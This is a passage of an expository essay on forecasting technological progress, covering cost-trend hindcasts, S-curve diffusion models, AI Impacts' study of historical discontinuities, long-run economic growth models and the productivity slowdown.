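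Solar modules have continued to get cheaper since 2013, as the central forecast implied, but this is only a weak test of the method. For 2024, the same formula gives a median of 27 cents and a 95% range from 6 cents to $1.28, so prices could have fallen by nine-tenths or risen by half and stayed within that range. The thousands of hindcasts are much better evidence about the method than one decade of prices for one technology, especially as Farmer and Lafond chose solar as their example when its record was already famous.

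Lafond and colleagues later estimated a slightly faster decline of 0.12 a year, using 41 yearly prices instead of 34. At that rate, the price would fall from 82 cents to 11 cents in seventeen years, rather than to 15 cents.

An earlier forecast was for the cost of solar electricity rather than of modules. Using data through 2009, Nagy and colleagues predicted that electricity from residential systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030, with an expected error in either direction of a factor of two for 2020 and about a factor of five for 2030. By 2014 a developer had won a contract in Dubai with an encouraging bid of 6 cents, but it was for a large plant in a desert, and electricity from large plants costs about a third less than electricity from residential systems. Modules are also only part of the cost of either kind of system. Installation costs have fallen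 more slowly than module prices, and storage becomes more important as solar supplies more of the grid.

### Forecasting how far a technology will spread

Percentage growth in a technology's use must eventually slow, even though its cost can keep falling by a constant percentage for a long time. Farmer and Lafond extended the past growth of solar energy and found that it could supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. At 37% growth a year, it would supply all of that consumption about five years later. Forecasters therefore often model a technology's use with an S-curve, which rises slowly at first, then rapidly, and then levels off.

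The ceiling of an S-curve is hard to estimate in advance because the early part of the curve looks much like exponential growth. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, showed that standard methods tend to underestimate the ceiling, and that this bias can persist even when a technology has completed 30% of its growth. This may help explain why energy forecasters have repeatedly underestimated renewables.

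Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, collected the histories of 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. They found that the curves had very similar shapes, best fitted by an asymmetric S-curve called the Bertalanffy–Richards curve. They combined this curve with information from past technologies to forecast new ones. In tests on past data, their central forecasts were typically within a factor of two, even decades ahead and when a technology had reached only 5% of its final level. Tankwa, Vazquez Bassat and colleagues (2025), in *Technological progress at national level*, found that the simpler, symmetric logistic curve worked well for 27 technologies tracked country by country.

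The method of Wagenvoort and colleagues gives a median forecast for solar power of about 85 petawatt-hours a year in 2050, similar to all the useful energy the world consumes today. The 90% interval runs from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours, or from about a fifth of today's useful energy to more than three times all of it. The interval for wind is much narrower, from 4 to 17 petawatt-hours.

A sixteen-fold 90% interval is consistent with forecasts that are typically within a factor of two, if the errors follow a bell curve in logs. In that case, half of outcomes will be within a factor of about 1.8 of the median. The interval is wider because it also has to include errors much larger than the typical one.

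The width of the interval also depends on statistical choices. Wagenvoort's thesis gives a version of the same solar forecast with a median of roughly 80 petawatt-hours and a 90% interval from 13 to 470, a 36-fold range. The two versions have nearly the same median, but their upper limits differ by more than half. Wagenvoort and colleagues conclude that even the most aggressive scenarios from the main climate and energy bodies are too pessimistic about solar. Someone could accept their median and still consider the extremes very uncertain.

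### What the records leave out

The hindcasts are much less informative about forecasts fifty years ahead than about forecasts ten years ahead. Of the 53 technologies that Farmer and Lafond tested, only American milk had a record longer than 40 years. Each hindcast used six years to estimate the trend, so only milk prices could test a forecast more than 34 years ahead. Milk also improved by only about 2% a year, so its record is weak evidence of what happens to a technology that improves by 10% or 50% a year for half a century.

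The sample is also lopsided. Farmer and Lafond classed 39 of the 53 technologies as chemicals, and much of that data came from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book. Researchers took whatever records they could find, often from earlier papers written to illustrate falling costs. Products that failed after a year or two rarely leave a usable series. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten unbroken years of data, and Wagenvoort kept only technologies with a complete S-curve. The S-curve results are therefore hard to apply to a young technology such as AI, because a forecaster doesn't know whether it will mature as those technologies did.

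Farmer and Lafond also used hindsight to choose which technologies to include in their hindcasts. They judged whether each technology was improving from its complete record, including the years they would then try to predict, and removed 13, including nuclear power. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known to leave nuclear power out. The published errors therefore apply to technologies that did get cheaper, and the errors would probably be larger for someone choosing among promising new technologies. Farmer and Lafond got similar results when they repeated their analysis with random halves of the remaining 53, but this cannot correct for the earlier exclusions.

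Poor data, however, might have made the forecast errors larger. For example, a television from 1950 and one from 1970 each count as one unit, even though the later one is better. Farmer and Lafond argued that data with consistent units would probably make forecasts more accurate, so their results were a lower bound on the accuracy possible.

Most of this work comes from one group of researchers. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond 2025) reviews a decade of the group's work at the Institute for New Economic Thinking in Oxford. J. Doyne Farmer is an author of the 2013 comparison, the random-walk study, the later test of Wright's law and the paper on 120 S-curves. The first three draw on largely the same database. Their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between separate teams using separate data would be.

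None of these methods can forecast the cost of a technology that doesn't exist yet. With no past changes to average, m is zero and the second term of the error formula has no finite value. Even a series that outlasts particular inventions, like the cost of a calculation, may not improve at a constant rate. Over long periods, computing improved faster than exponentially, and Farmer and Lafond suggested that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over spans of fifty years or less.

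## How often breakthroughs have broken a trend

The cost records in Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts were mostly too short to include the rare, enormous advances that Taleb had in mind. Estimating how often such advances happen requires longer histories and measures other than cost. AI Impacts, a research project, collected such data because it wanted to know whether artificial intelligence was likely to improve in a sudden leap. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends, including the height of the tallest structures and the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

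### Measuring a jump in years

The researchers gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced suddenly. For each one they pursued, they looked for a quantity with a historical record, such as the pounds of cotton one worker could clean in a day. They compared each new value in the record with the value implied by the earlier trend.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a quantity that stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but five of those years have already passed, so the jump is 95 years. If past growth looked exponential, the researchers used percentage growth instead. They recorded every jump of at least ten years and called those of at least 100 years large.

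The same improvement counts as a bigger jump in a slow-moving field, so the study is more informative about fields that had barely moved for centuries than about fields like computing, where an advance would have to be enormous to count. Chess program ratings had no jump of even ten years between 1984 and 2018. They followed the trend so closely that a four-year lead in 2008 stood out.

The researchers called a jump robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new value to fall outside any plausible continuation of it. This excludes cases like Columbus's second voyage, whose speed was 1,465 years ahead of the trend for Atlantic crossings. AI Impacts attributes that jump to chance variation, an experienced crew and Columbus having a known destination this time.

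They found 88 jumps of at least ten years, 39 of which were large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and ten events produced all of these. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, lists the ten:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun, a German artillery piece of the First World War
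- nuclear weapons
- the intercontinental ballistic missile
- a ceramic superconductor discovered in 1987

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large robust jump. On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance of such a jump in any given year. But these jumps supplied about 14% of the progress in an average trend, and 38% in trends that had at least one. Someone who forecast by extending the earlier rate would usually have been right for a long time and then missed a big share of the total progress.

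### Why some trends jumped

Nuclear weapons relied on a physical phenomenon that no earlier explosive had used. In 1940, nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT, weight for weight. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, puts the best explosive of 1945 at 4,500 times the power of TNT and the best of 1960 at 5 million times. In the thousand years before nuclear weapons, explosives had improved about fourfold, or two doublings. The first bombs added eleven more, which would have taken more than 5,000 years at that rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact data and gets about 7,000 years. It attributes the jump to the huge gap between chemical and nuclear energy rather than to the chain reaction.

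Nobody could have predicted nuclear weapons by studying explosives. According to AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, most physicists did not consider them plausible until about 1939. Within a few years, the United States had spent roughly 1% of a year's GDP on them.

The 1987 superconductor was also a new kind of thing. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. The accepted theory, from 1957, seemed to rule out any that worked above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees Celsius above absolute zero). In 1986, physicists found a ceramic that worked at around that limit, and a year later a related one worked at over 90 kelvin, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the previous rate. A forecaster who had used the theory to set a ceiling would have been wrong by a factor of three, so ruling out what physics forbids is a good method only if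 we understand the physics.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, put crossing speed 351 years ahead of the trend, but aeroplanes had not suddenly become faster. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane could reach about 30 mph, roughly the speed of the fastest liners a few years later. If it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. By the time aeroplanes had the range to cross the Atlantic, sixteen years of improvements had made them about four times as fast as ships, and the whole gain appeared in the crossing record at once.

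The intercontinental missile crossed a similar threshold. An unpowered projectile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross even the narrowest part of the Atlantic, so the first ballistic missile able to do it had to far exceed the existing speed record. The fastest aircraft in the series, from 1945, had crossed at 288 knots. The Soviet R-7 of 1957 flew at about 10,000 knots. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* counts this as a jump of about 500 years of progress.

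Grace points out that someone could have predicted this jump by watching rockets as well as aircraft. Rocket speeds were rising faster, and simple physics shows how fast a rocket must go to reach another continent. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Got the ICBM* reports that Air Force leaders already recognised the missile's potential in the 1940s, though they expected it to supplement bombers rather than replace them.

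The method requires a forecaster to follow technologies that do not yet hold the record and to know what they must achieve before they can compete for it. Telegraphs worked on land before 1858, so a forecaster could also have applied the method to the Atlantic cable, though not to predict the year when a cable would survive being laid. The method would not have helped with nuclear weapons in 1935, because there were no earlier, weaker nuclear bombs to track.

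Other jumps happened because someone decided to spend an unusual amount on something. The *Great Eastern* seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. As far as Grace can tell, it was built because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought it would be a good idea. He designed it to take passengers to the Far East, but the demand never appeared, and the ship lost money for years before its owners sold it and it was used to lay telegraph cables. It apparently took forty years for anyone to build a larger one. The Paris Gun may be a similar case. It could fire a shell 25 miles into the air, but it was so inaccurate that it could hit only a target the size of a city, and the Germans wanted it mainly to frighten Parisians. Such a gun may have been possible for some time before anyone thought it worth building, and no trend in technology would have shown when someone would.

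### Famous inventions that made no clear jump

Penicillin is probably the most surprising absence from the list. AI Impacts looked at syphilis, one of its main early uses, and found no point between 1916 and 2015 when progress in reducing American syphilis deaths jumped even ten years ahead of the earlier trend. The fastest fall in deaths began slightly before doctors could have been using penicillin widely. An earlier drug, nicknamed the "magic bullet", seems to have worked almost as well for patients who took it, but the treatment was terrible. Penicillin's advantage was largely that more people could bear to take it, and the researchers could not find good data on that.

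Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, a machine for removing seeds from cotton, was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend in output per worker, though the researchers did not consider this estimate robust. Two obscure gins from 1747 and 1788 look like far bigger advances, but that may only be because we know so little about earlier machines. American cotton production was already growing very fast before Whitney's gin and continued along the same path afterward.

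The Haber process, which makes fertiliser from nitrogen in the air, seems not to have been an unusually large improvement in energy efficiency either. AI Impacts' *Incomplete case studies of discontinuous progress* suggests that it was the improvement that made producing fertiliser this way affordable. An ordinary step along a smooth trend can therefore be famous because it makes a technology affordable.

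Whether a breakthrough breaks a trend can depend as much on the measure as on the invention. The first Atlantic cable put the speed of a very short message 2,085 years ahead of its trend. But the cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. A measure that combines how much information a system can carry with how far it can send it grew smoothly from 1840 to 2015.

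Early nuclear weapons also show no sign of a leap in explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts estimates that building one more bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, in 2014 dollars, while a ton of TNT cost about $10,500. The comparison is rough, and it understates the cost of conventional bombs because the TNT price leaves out the rest of the bomb. An analyst who tracked only explosive power per dollar would have seen nothing remarkable in 1945 and missed that one aircraft could now destroy a city.

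AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* offers a reason cost might be smoother. If people care a lot about a measure, they search hard for improvements, and there are usually plenty of small ones to find. The study's counts fit this explanation. The 16 trends in product features that were not the product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. This is encouraging for cost forecasts, but only three trends were attempts to measure overall value for money. None of them had a jump, though they were also the hardest to measure, so the researchers may have missed some.

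### When the rate changes too

Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply at least once. In 14 of them, a sharp change coincided with a jump. She warns that this was a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, further fast progress is much more likely after a jump. The random-walk model would not capture this because it keeps the rate of improvement fixed.

Part of the connection probably comes from the method. Imagine a record that people break every 20 years, and suppose the rate of progress rises tenfold just after one of these dates. The next record will contain 200 years of progress at the old rate, so the method will report a 180-year jump even though the improvement was perfectly gradual. The researchers also switched to a new, faster trend only after two surprising values in a row. Grace thinks something like this happened with the Pyramid of Djoser,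 which was the first of five record-breaking pyramids built within about a century. (Nobody then built anything taller than the last of them for nearly four thousand years, so a forecaster who expected the new rate to last would have been badly wrong as well.)

Aircraft speed records show how quickly a change of rate can come to matter more than a jump. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, set a record that was 19 years ahead of the trend. Records had been rising by 16 mph a year, so the jump was about 300 mph. They then rose by an average of 129 mph a year, which was 113 mph a year more than before. After three years at the new rate, missing the change of rate would have caused a larger forecast error than missing the jump.

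The printing press seems to have mattered mostly by speeding up the growth of book production. AI Impacts did not find a robust jump in the number of books produced in Western Europe, because the figures come only every 50 or 100 years and the rise after the press was not much larger than others in nearby centuries. But the doubling time fell from 104 years to 43. Over three centuries, production would multiply by about 7 at the old rate and by about 126 at the new one. Someone who knew about the first printed books but expected growth to return to its old rate would therefore underestimate production by a factor of 17 after three centuries.

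### Doubts about the counts

AI Impacts went looking for jumps, so its 38 trends are not typical. The researchers asked for examples on Facebook and Quora, and searched for images of graphs with abrupt changes. They also offered rewards, which Discover reported as $50 to $500 for a strong case. They describe their figures as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. The bound is loose because they studied some trends for short periods and may have missed jumps at other times.

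Old records are also sparse. If two intermediate ships or bridges are missing, a gradual improvement will look sudden. The researchers tried hardest to find data from just before each apparent jump, where a gap would be most misleading, but they expected many small errors to remain. Grace would not have been surprised if one or two of the ten events changed after more work, but would have been surprised if more than three did.

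A more serious problem is that researchers have to decide what the earlier trend was. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes were growing exponentially. The researchers had no full record for all ships, so they used the largest ships of the Royal Navy, whose growth had been closer to hyperbolic. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* reports that the naval records themselves contain no jumps of more than ten years when measured against the same curve.

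That does not make the *Great Eastern* predictable, because the hyperbola would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, about a decade after the ship's launch. Even a far larger ship launched at the same time could not have been much more than a decade ahead of the curve.

Sempere (2020), in *Added techprior database*, tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had presumably not been thinking about jumps. The list includes condoms, roller coasters and perpetual motion machines. He read a little of each technology's history, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether there had been a discontinuity. He thought 19 had one, 13 might have and 18 probably didn't. He rated the discontinuity as big for 12 of the 50 technologies (24%), including aviation, printing, radar and transistors.

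Although his sample is better than AI Impacts', his measurements are worse. For radar, for example, his whole explanation is that development was "extremely fast during the war". He suspected that his interest in the subject made him see too many jumps, and guessed that about a third of the big ones would count as large and robust after a proper investigation, which would be 4 technologies out of 50, or 8%.

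A researcher from AI Impacts replied that the project had studied eight of the same technologies, of which Sempere had rated seven as big and one as medium. The project had found large, robust jumps in three of the eight, which roughly supports his guess of a third, although eight cases are very few. The researcher added that some of Sempere's categories, such as robotics, were very broad, and that a broad field could easily contain one jump even if most of its individual trends had none.

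Another critic went through the twelve big cases and doubted several. Petroleum use took off after 1850, but any better product can spread quickly when it replaces a worse one, so the rapid spread doesn't show that people's ability to heat their homes suddenly improved. Radar got better fast because governments poured money into it, as someone who believes in steady progress would expect. Sempere's candidate for transistors was the MOSFET, the type now used in computer chips, but the first ones were slower and less reliable than the transistors they later replaced. When the MOSFET appeared in 1959, the cost of computing kept falling at almost the same rate.

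A third participant thought the whole exercise nearly useless, and argued that with enough hindsight and archival data, someone can find a measure on which any development looks smooth, perhaps one that only a few specialists were following at the time. Large ships, for example, arrived suddenly for the Aztecs, even though shipbuilding had improved gradually elsewhere. This is a good objection to inferring from a smooth graph that society will have time to adapt. It is a weaker objection to forecasting, provided that someone could have chosen the smooth measure beforehand and had access to the data.

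### From one trend to many

Sempere also estimated how often jumps happen. Among technologies with big jumps, the first came on average 88 years after 1750 or after the technology began, whichever was later. He turned this into a rate of about 1% a year for technologies that ever jump. If about 10% of technologies ever jump, the overall rate is 0.1% a year, the same as AI Impacts' figure. The match is limited evidence for that rate, because Sempere had guessed how many jumps were robust, and his average leaves out technologies that will jump later.

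AI Impacts' 0.1% is an average of the rates in separate trends, so a trend with a 100-year record counts as much as one with a 5,000-year record. Pooling all the years gives about 0.02%, but that figure mostly reflects the early millennia, when progress was slow and for which the data are poor. For the next century, 0.1% seems the more sensible starting point, although it is probably too high because the project was looking for jumps.

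At 0.1% a year, a trend's chance of going a century without a large robust jump is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, which leaves a 10% chance of at least one jump. With ten independent trends, the chance that at least one jumps over a century is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%.

| Independent trends | Chance of a large jump in 30 years, at 0.1% a year | In 100 years, at 0.1% a year | In 100 years, at 0.02% a year |
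|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10% | 2% |
| 10 | 26% | 63% | 18% |
| 50 | 78% | 99% | 63% |

Real trends are not independent. The 1919 flight broke two of AI Impacts' trends at once, one for passengers and one for weapons, and four of the ten events on the list involved crossing the Atlantic. Jumps may also come mostly from a minority of technologies. If each of ten technologies has a 0.1% chance of jumping each year, the chance that at least one jumps within a century is 63%. If instead only one technology in ten can jump, at 1% a year, that chance falls to 48%. Both effects make a century without jumps more likely, but they also make jumps tend to cluster.

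So a forecaster can have a good chance of projecting a single trend a century ahead without meeting a large jump, but little chance of predicting that century's technology as a whole. A mining company forecasting the price of one metal may need only one trend to hold, while a defence ministry has to consider every technology that could become a weapon, and a jump in any one of them could ruin its plans.

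## Whether economic growth and research output have been steady

Jumps in individual technologies could partly cancel out across a whole economy, and they seem to have done so in the United States. Charles Jones's *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* describes growth in American income per person as surprisingly stable over the past 150 years, at 2% a year. At that rate, income doubles every 35 years and grows about twentyfold in 150. Plotted on a logarithmic scale, income per person is close to a straight line, even though the period includes the Great Depression, two world wars and the arrival of electricity, cars and computers.

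Jones's breakdown of the causes makes this steadiness less reassuring. He argues that long-run living standards depend on growth in the number of people worldwide searching for ideas. But American growth since the 1950s has also come from rising education and a rising share of resources going into research, neither of which can continue indefinitely. The share of young people who go to university, for example, can't keep rising once nearly all of them go.

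Total output has grown less steadily than income per person. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) puts growth in American income per person at 1.7% a year since 1820. Over that time, population growth fell from 2.9% a year to 0.7%.

### Growth over ten thousand years

A 150-year record covers little more than 1% of the time since people began farming. On Roodman's figures, gross world product rose from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $741 billion in 1820 and $73.6 trillion in 2019. It doubled about every 1,300 years on average before 1820 and about every 30 years afterwards. Someone in 1820 who expected growth to continue at its long-run average would have predicted an increase of about 11% over the next two centuries, but output grew about a hundredfold.

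Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so most of the early growth was in population. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer explained the acceleration with a feedback loop. More people have more ideas, and everyone can use the same idea at once. Better farming methods then feed more people, who have more ideas. Kremer found that the population growth rate had risen roughly in proportion to population, a pattern called hyperbolic growth.

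Roodman uses a more flexible equation, which in its simplest form is

growth rate = s × yᴮ.

Here y is gross world product, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly the growth rate responds to the size of the economy. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever the economy does, as Kremer found for population. Any value above 0 makes the curve reach infinity at a finite date. Roodman estimates B at 0.55 for the period since 10,000 BCE, with a standard error of 0.05.

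With B at 0.55, each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by 46%, so the next doubling takes 68% as long. If one doubling took 20 years, the next would take about 14 and the one after that about 9, and the economy would become infinite 63 years from the start of the first doubling.

Roodman's full model adds random shocks, to allow for events like the Black Death, and these greatly affect the timing. In twenty simulated histories that all began with the real economy of 10,000 BCE, output exploded by 3000 BCE in one and had still not exploded by 5000 CE in others. When he started from actual output in 2019, the median date at which output became infinite was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. The fitted curve reaches $500 trillion in 2037 and about $31 quadrillion at the start of 2046. Davidson writes in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that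 the model gives a 50% chance that the world economy will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043.

The 16-year margin is far too narrow for a real forecast, because it leaves out the chance that the equation has the wrong form. Without the shocks, a curve that reaches infinity in 2047 would have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019, but actual growth averaged about 3.7% a year from 2000 to 2019.

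Roodman found a similar problem when he tested his model against past data. He fitted it to data up to 1700, simulated many possible futures, and found that actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of them. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also surprisingly high, even when he included the earlier growth in the data. All four values since 1990 were low compared with the model's predictions. The industrial revolution was therefore more abrupt than the model's smooth acceleration implies, and recent growth has been slower.

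### Why constant growth is hard to explain

Roodman's model has some basis in standard economics, which leads to something similar if the rate of technological improvement depends on output. In the model that Robert Solow published in 1956, people reinvest part of what they produce in machines and buildings, while technology improves at a fixed rate that the model doesn't explain. Economic growth settles to a constant rate because of that assumption about technology. But richer societies spend more on research, so we would expect the rate of technological improvement to depend on output too.

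Roodman gives an example of what happens if it does. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, all four inputs double. Twice as many skilled workers and machines would double output by themselves, and twice as much technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. People now have four times as much to reinvest, so over the next generation they add four units to each input instead of one. Each input triples, from 2 to 6, so output reaches 36 and growth speeds up from fourfold to ninefold per generation.

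If growth works this way, we need to explain why American growth has been so constant. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, points to the demographic transition, in which families have fewer children as countries get richer. For most of history, more output led to more people, who had more ideas. This feedback loop ended once extra output stopped leading to more people. Davidson also argues that if ideas get harder to find, population has to grow exponentially just to keep economic growth constant. On this account, we should expect both the long acceleration and the steady growth since about 1880.

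I find this the most persuasive way to reconcile the two records, but it does little to support a forecast of another two centuries of 2% growth.

 Even the high version of the United Nations' 2019 projections had world population growth slowing from 1% a year to 0.7% by 2100.

Roodman doesn't expect output to become infinite. Inventions take time to spread, and a simulation with fixed time steps produces enormous numbers but never infinity. When he added depletable natural resources to the model, the same acceleration ended in a crash. He thinks AI is the most likely cause of another economic explosion. He leaves open whether the steady growth of the last two centuries is a pause in the acceleration or the start of a permanent slowdown.

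### Smooth acceleration or a few sudden changes

The economist Robin Hanson interprets the same history as a series of periods, each with its own constant growth rate. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) estimates world output back to two million BCE and fits a model with three modes. Output doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting mode and every 909 years in the farming mode, which became dominant around 4900 BCE. It doubles every 6.3 years in the industrial mode, which takes over so gradually that it becomes dominant only in 2020.

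Hanson also tried adding exponential curves together. A sum of four was off from the data by an average of 1.8%, while the best hyperbola was off by 10% and reached infinity in 2004. But the sum has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has two or three, so we would expect the sum to fit better even if neither model were right.

In Hanson's three-mode model, each mode grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before. If the next transition were similar, world output would start doubling every one to three weeks. In the final version of the paper, from later in 2000, Hanson suggests "weakly" that such a mode might appear within the next century.

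Hanson's evidence for when the industrial mode will end is very weak. He assumed that it would last for as many doublings as an earlier mode had. In his preferred model, this gave dates of 1976 and 1996, both already past. The four-exponential version gave 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162. The preferred model also implies that growth should now be speeding up towards nearly 12% a year. Hanson put the doubling time at roughly 15 years when he was writing, but on Roodman's figures the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years.

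Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, doubts that the early data support any of these models. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all came from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also looked at archaeological datasets that economists had apparently not used. The best-grounded data were at least weakly in tension with hyperbolic growth. He concluded that a single change in the growth rate around the industrial revolution explains the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration.

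The early acceleration in population growth could be the result of a modest error in one estimate. Commonly used estimates put world population at 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. By these estimates, population doubled about every 1,850 years before the year 1 and every 1,130 years after it. But if the true figure for the year 1 was 255 million, or 50% higher, the doubling times were about 1,670 and 2,030 years, which means growth slowed.

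The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, accepted that errors of this size were quite possible. He still preferred continuous acceleration, because growth clearly sped up after 1500, when the data are better, and a series of three exponentials fits that period badly. He also thought much of the appeal of Hanson's approach came from the popular idea that the agricultural and industrial revolutions were sudden, an idea no more reliable than the population figures.

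Roodman replied that Garfinkel had tested too narrow a claim. Garfinkel had mostly asked whether the growth rate rises in proportion to output, so that B equals 1, but growth accelerates towards infinity for any B above 0. Roodman accepted that the acceleration might have come in episodes, and that these might all be over. But he pointed out that Hanson's modes also lead to infinity if they keep arriving faster and faster. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration.

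The early data probably can't settle this. Even without them, it is clear that the growth rate changed enormously at least once, around the industrial revolution, and that this change would have been hard to predict from the earlier record. If it was the only such change in ten thousand years, another is unlikely in any given century, but if growth has been accelerating continuously, we should expect it to get faster. Roodman notes that giving his model even a tiny probability makes the average of our forecasts for future output infinite. That average is useless for planning, so a range of outcomes with rough probabilities is a better guide.

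### The productivity slowdown

More recent evidence points towards slower growth. In his 2016 book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, the economist Robert Gordon argued that the century after 1870 was exceptional because its great inventions, such as running water and electric light in homes, could transform daily life only once.

ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025) reports that American output per hour grew by 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007, and says the country is now in a productivity rut. Productivity growth has slowed in other countries too. In a 2024 review, Ian Goldin, Pantelis Koutroumpis, François Lafond and Julian Winkler found that annual growth in output per hour in five advanced economies was 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points lower after 2005 than in the previous decade. They attributed the slowdown to several causes, including weaker investment per worker, slower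 growth in trade and measurement errors.

Over fifty years, output per hour multiplies 2.7-fold at 2% a year but only 1.6-fold at 1%.

### Growth by constant amounts

Total factor productivity is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. In *Additive Growth*, the economist Thomas Philippon (2023) argues that it grows by a constant amount each year, so its percentage growth rate falls as its level rises. He thinks the slowdown is a puzzle only because economists expect productivity to grow exponentially.

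American productivity has risen each year since 1947 by about 2.5% of its 1947 level. Because this increase has stayed roughly constant while productivity has grown, the percentage growth rate has fallen. It was 2.5% at the start, 1.25% after 40 years, when productivity had doubled, and 1% after 60 years.

Philippon tested the idea with hindcasts. When he fitted both rules to data from 1947 to 1983, the exponential forecast for the following decades was much too high, while the additive one stayed close to what happened. In hindcasts from dates throughout the post-war period, the typical error at a horizon of twenty years was about 7% of average productivity for the additive rule and 11% for the exponential one. To check that this wasn't luck, he simulated 5,000 economies in which growth was exponential. The additive rule beat the exponential one by as much as it had in the real ten-year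 forecasts in only 2% of the simulations, or 4% of those in which growth happened to slow.

Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, extended the test to 23 countries. In their table, the additive rule has smaller ten-year forecast errors in every country except Greece, though they name Ireland as the exception in the text. For the United States, they began by giving the exponential rule a 90% probability. That probability barely changed until about the 1970s, but by 2022 the evidence had made them nearly certain that the additive rule was the better of the two. They acknowledge that they could not reject a curve that bends upwards less strongly than an exponential.

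How much the choice matters depends on the starting growth rate and the horizon. The table shows productivity as a multiple of its starting level.

| Starting growth rate | Years ahead | Additive | Exponential | Exponential divided by additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 1% | 100 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 2.5% | 50 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| 2.5% | 100 | 3.5 | 11.8 | 3.4 |

A forecaster who started from the 2.5% growth of 1947 and chose the wrong rule could be off by more than a factor of three after a century. With today's slower growth, the two forecasts differ by only about a third after a century, which is small compared with the likely error in forecasting the price of a single technology over fifty years. Over a thousand years, however, productivity would rise 11-fold under one rule and about 21,000-fold under the other.

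Living standards would grow faster than these figures suggest. Higher productivity makes it worthwhile to give each worker more capital, so output per hour rises by a larger amount each year even when total factor productivity rises by a constant amount. If capital receives a third of national income, doubling total factor productivity eventually multiplies output per hour by about 2.8.

The additive trend has itself changed, which is a bigger problem for long forecasts. Callum Jones and colleagues estimate that American productivity, set to 1 in 1890, grew by about 0.02 a year until the 1930s and by about 0.07 a year by 1950. Neither rule could have predicted this, and both gave forecasts for the 1950s that were far too low. Philippon finds two earlier changes in British income data, around 1650 and 1830. If such changes come every one or two centuries, there is roughly an even chance of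 one in the next hundred years.

All three changes were increases. The additive rule may therefore describe growth within each period, while growth over many centuries still accelerates.

GDP can also grow at a constant rate without inventiveness compounding. In the model in Horii's *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, a constant number of new products appears each year. Measured GDP can still grow by a steady percentage if the products' prices and sales follow a typical pattern after they are introduced. We therefore can't tell from GDP statistics alone whether each generation is producing more new things than the last.

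### The rising cost of steady progress

Even where progress has been steady, the effort behind it has not. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from an identity:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort.

If a thousand researchers produce 2% growth a year, and it later takes two thousand to produce the same 2%, research productivity (growth per researcher) has halved even though the growth rate hasn't changed.

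Moore's law is their best-known case. By the time of their study, keeping chips on that trend took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) puts the decline in the semiconductor industry's research productivity at about 6.8% a year, which halves it roughly every ten years.

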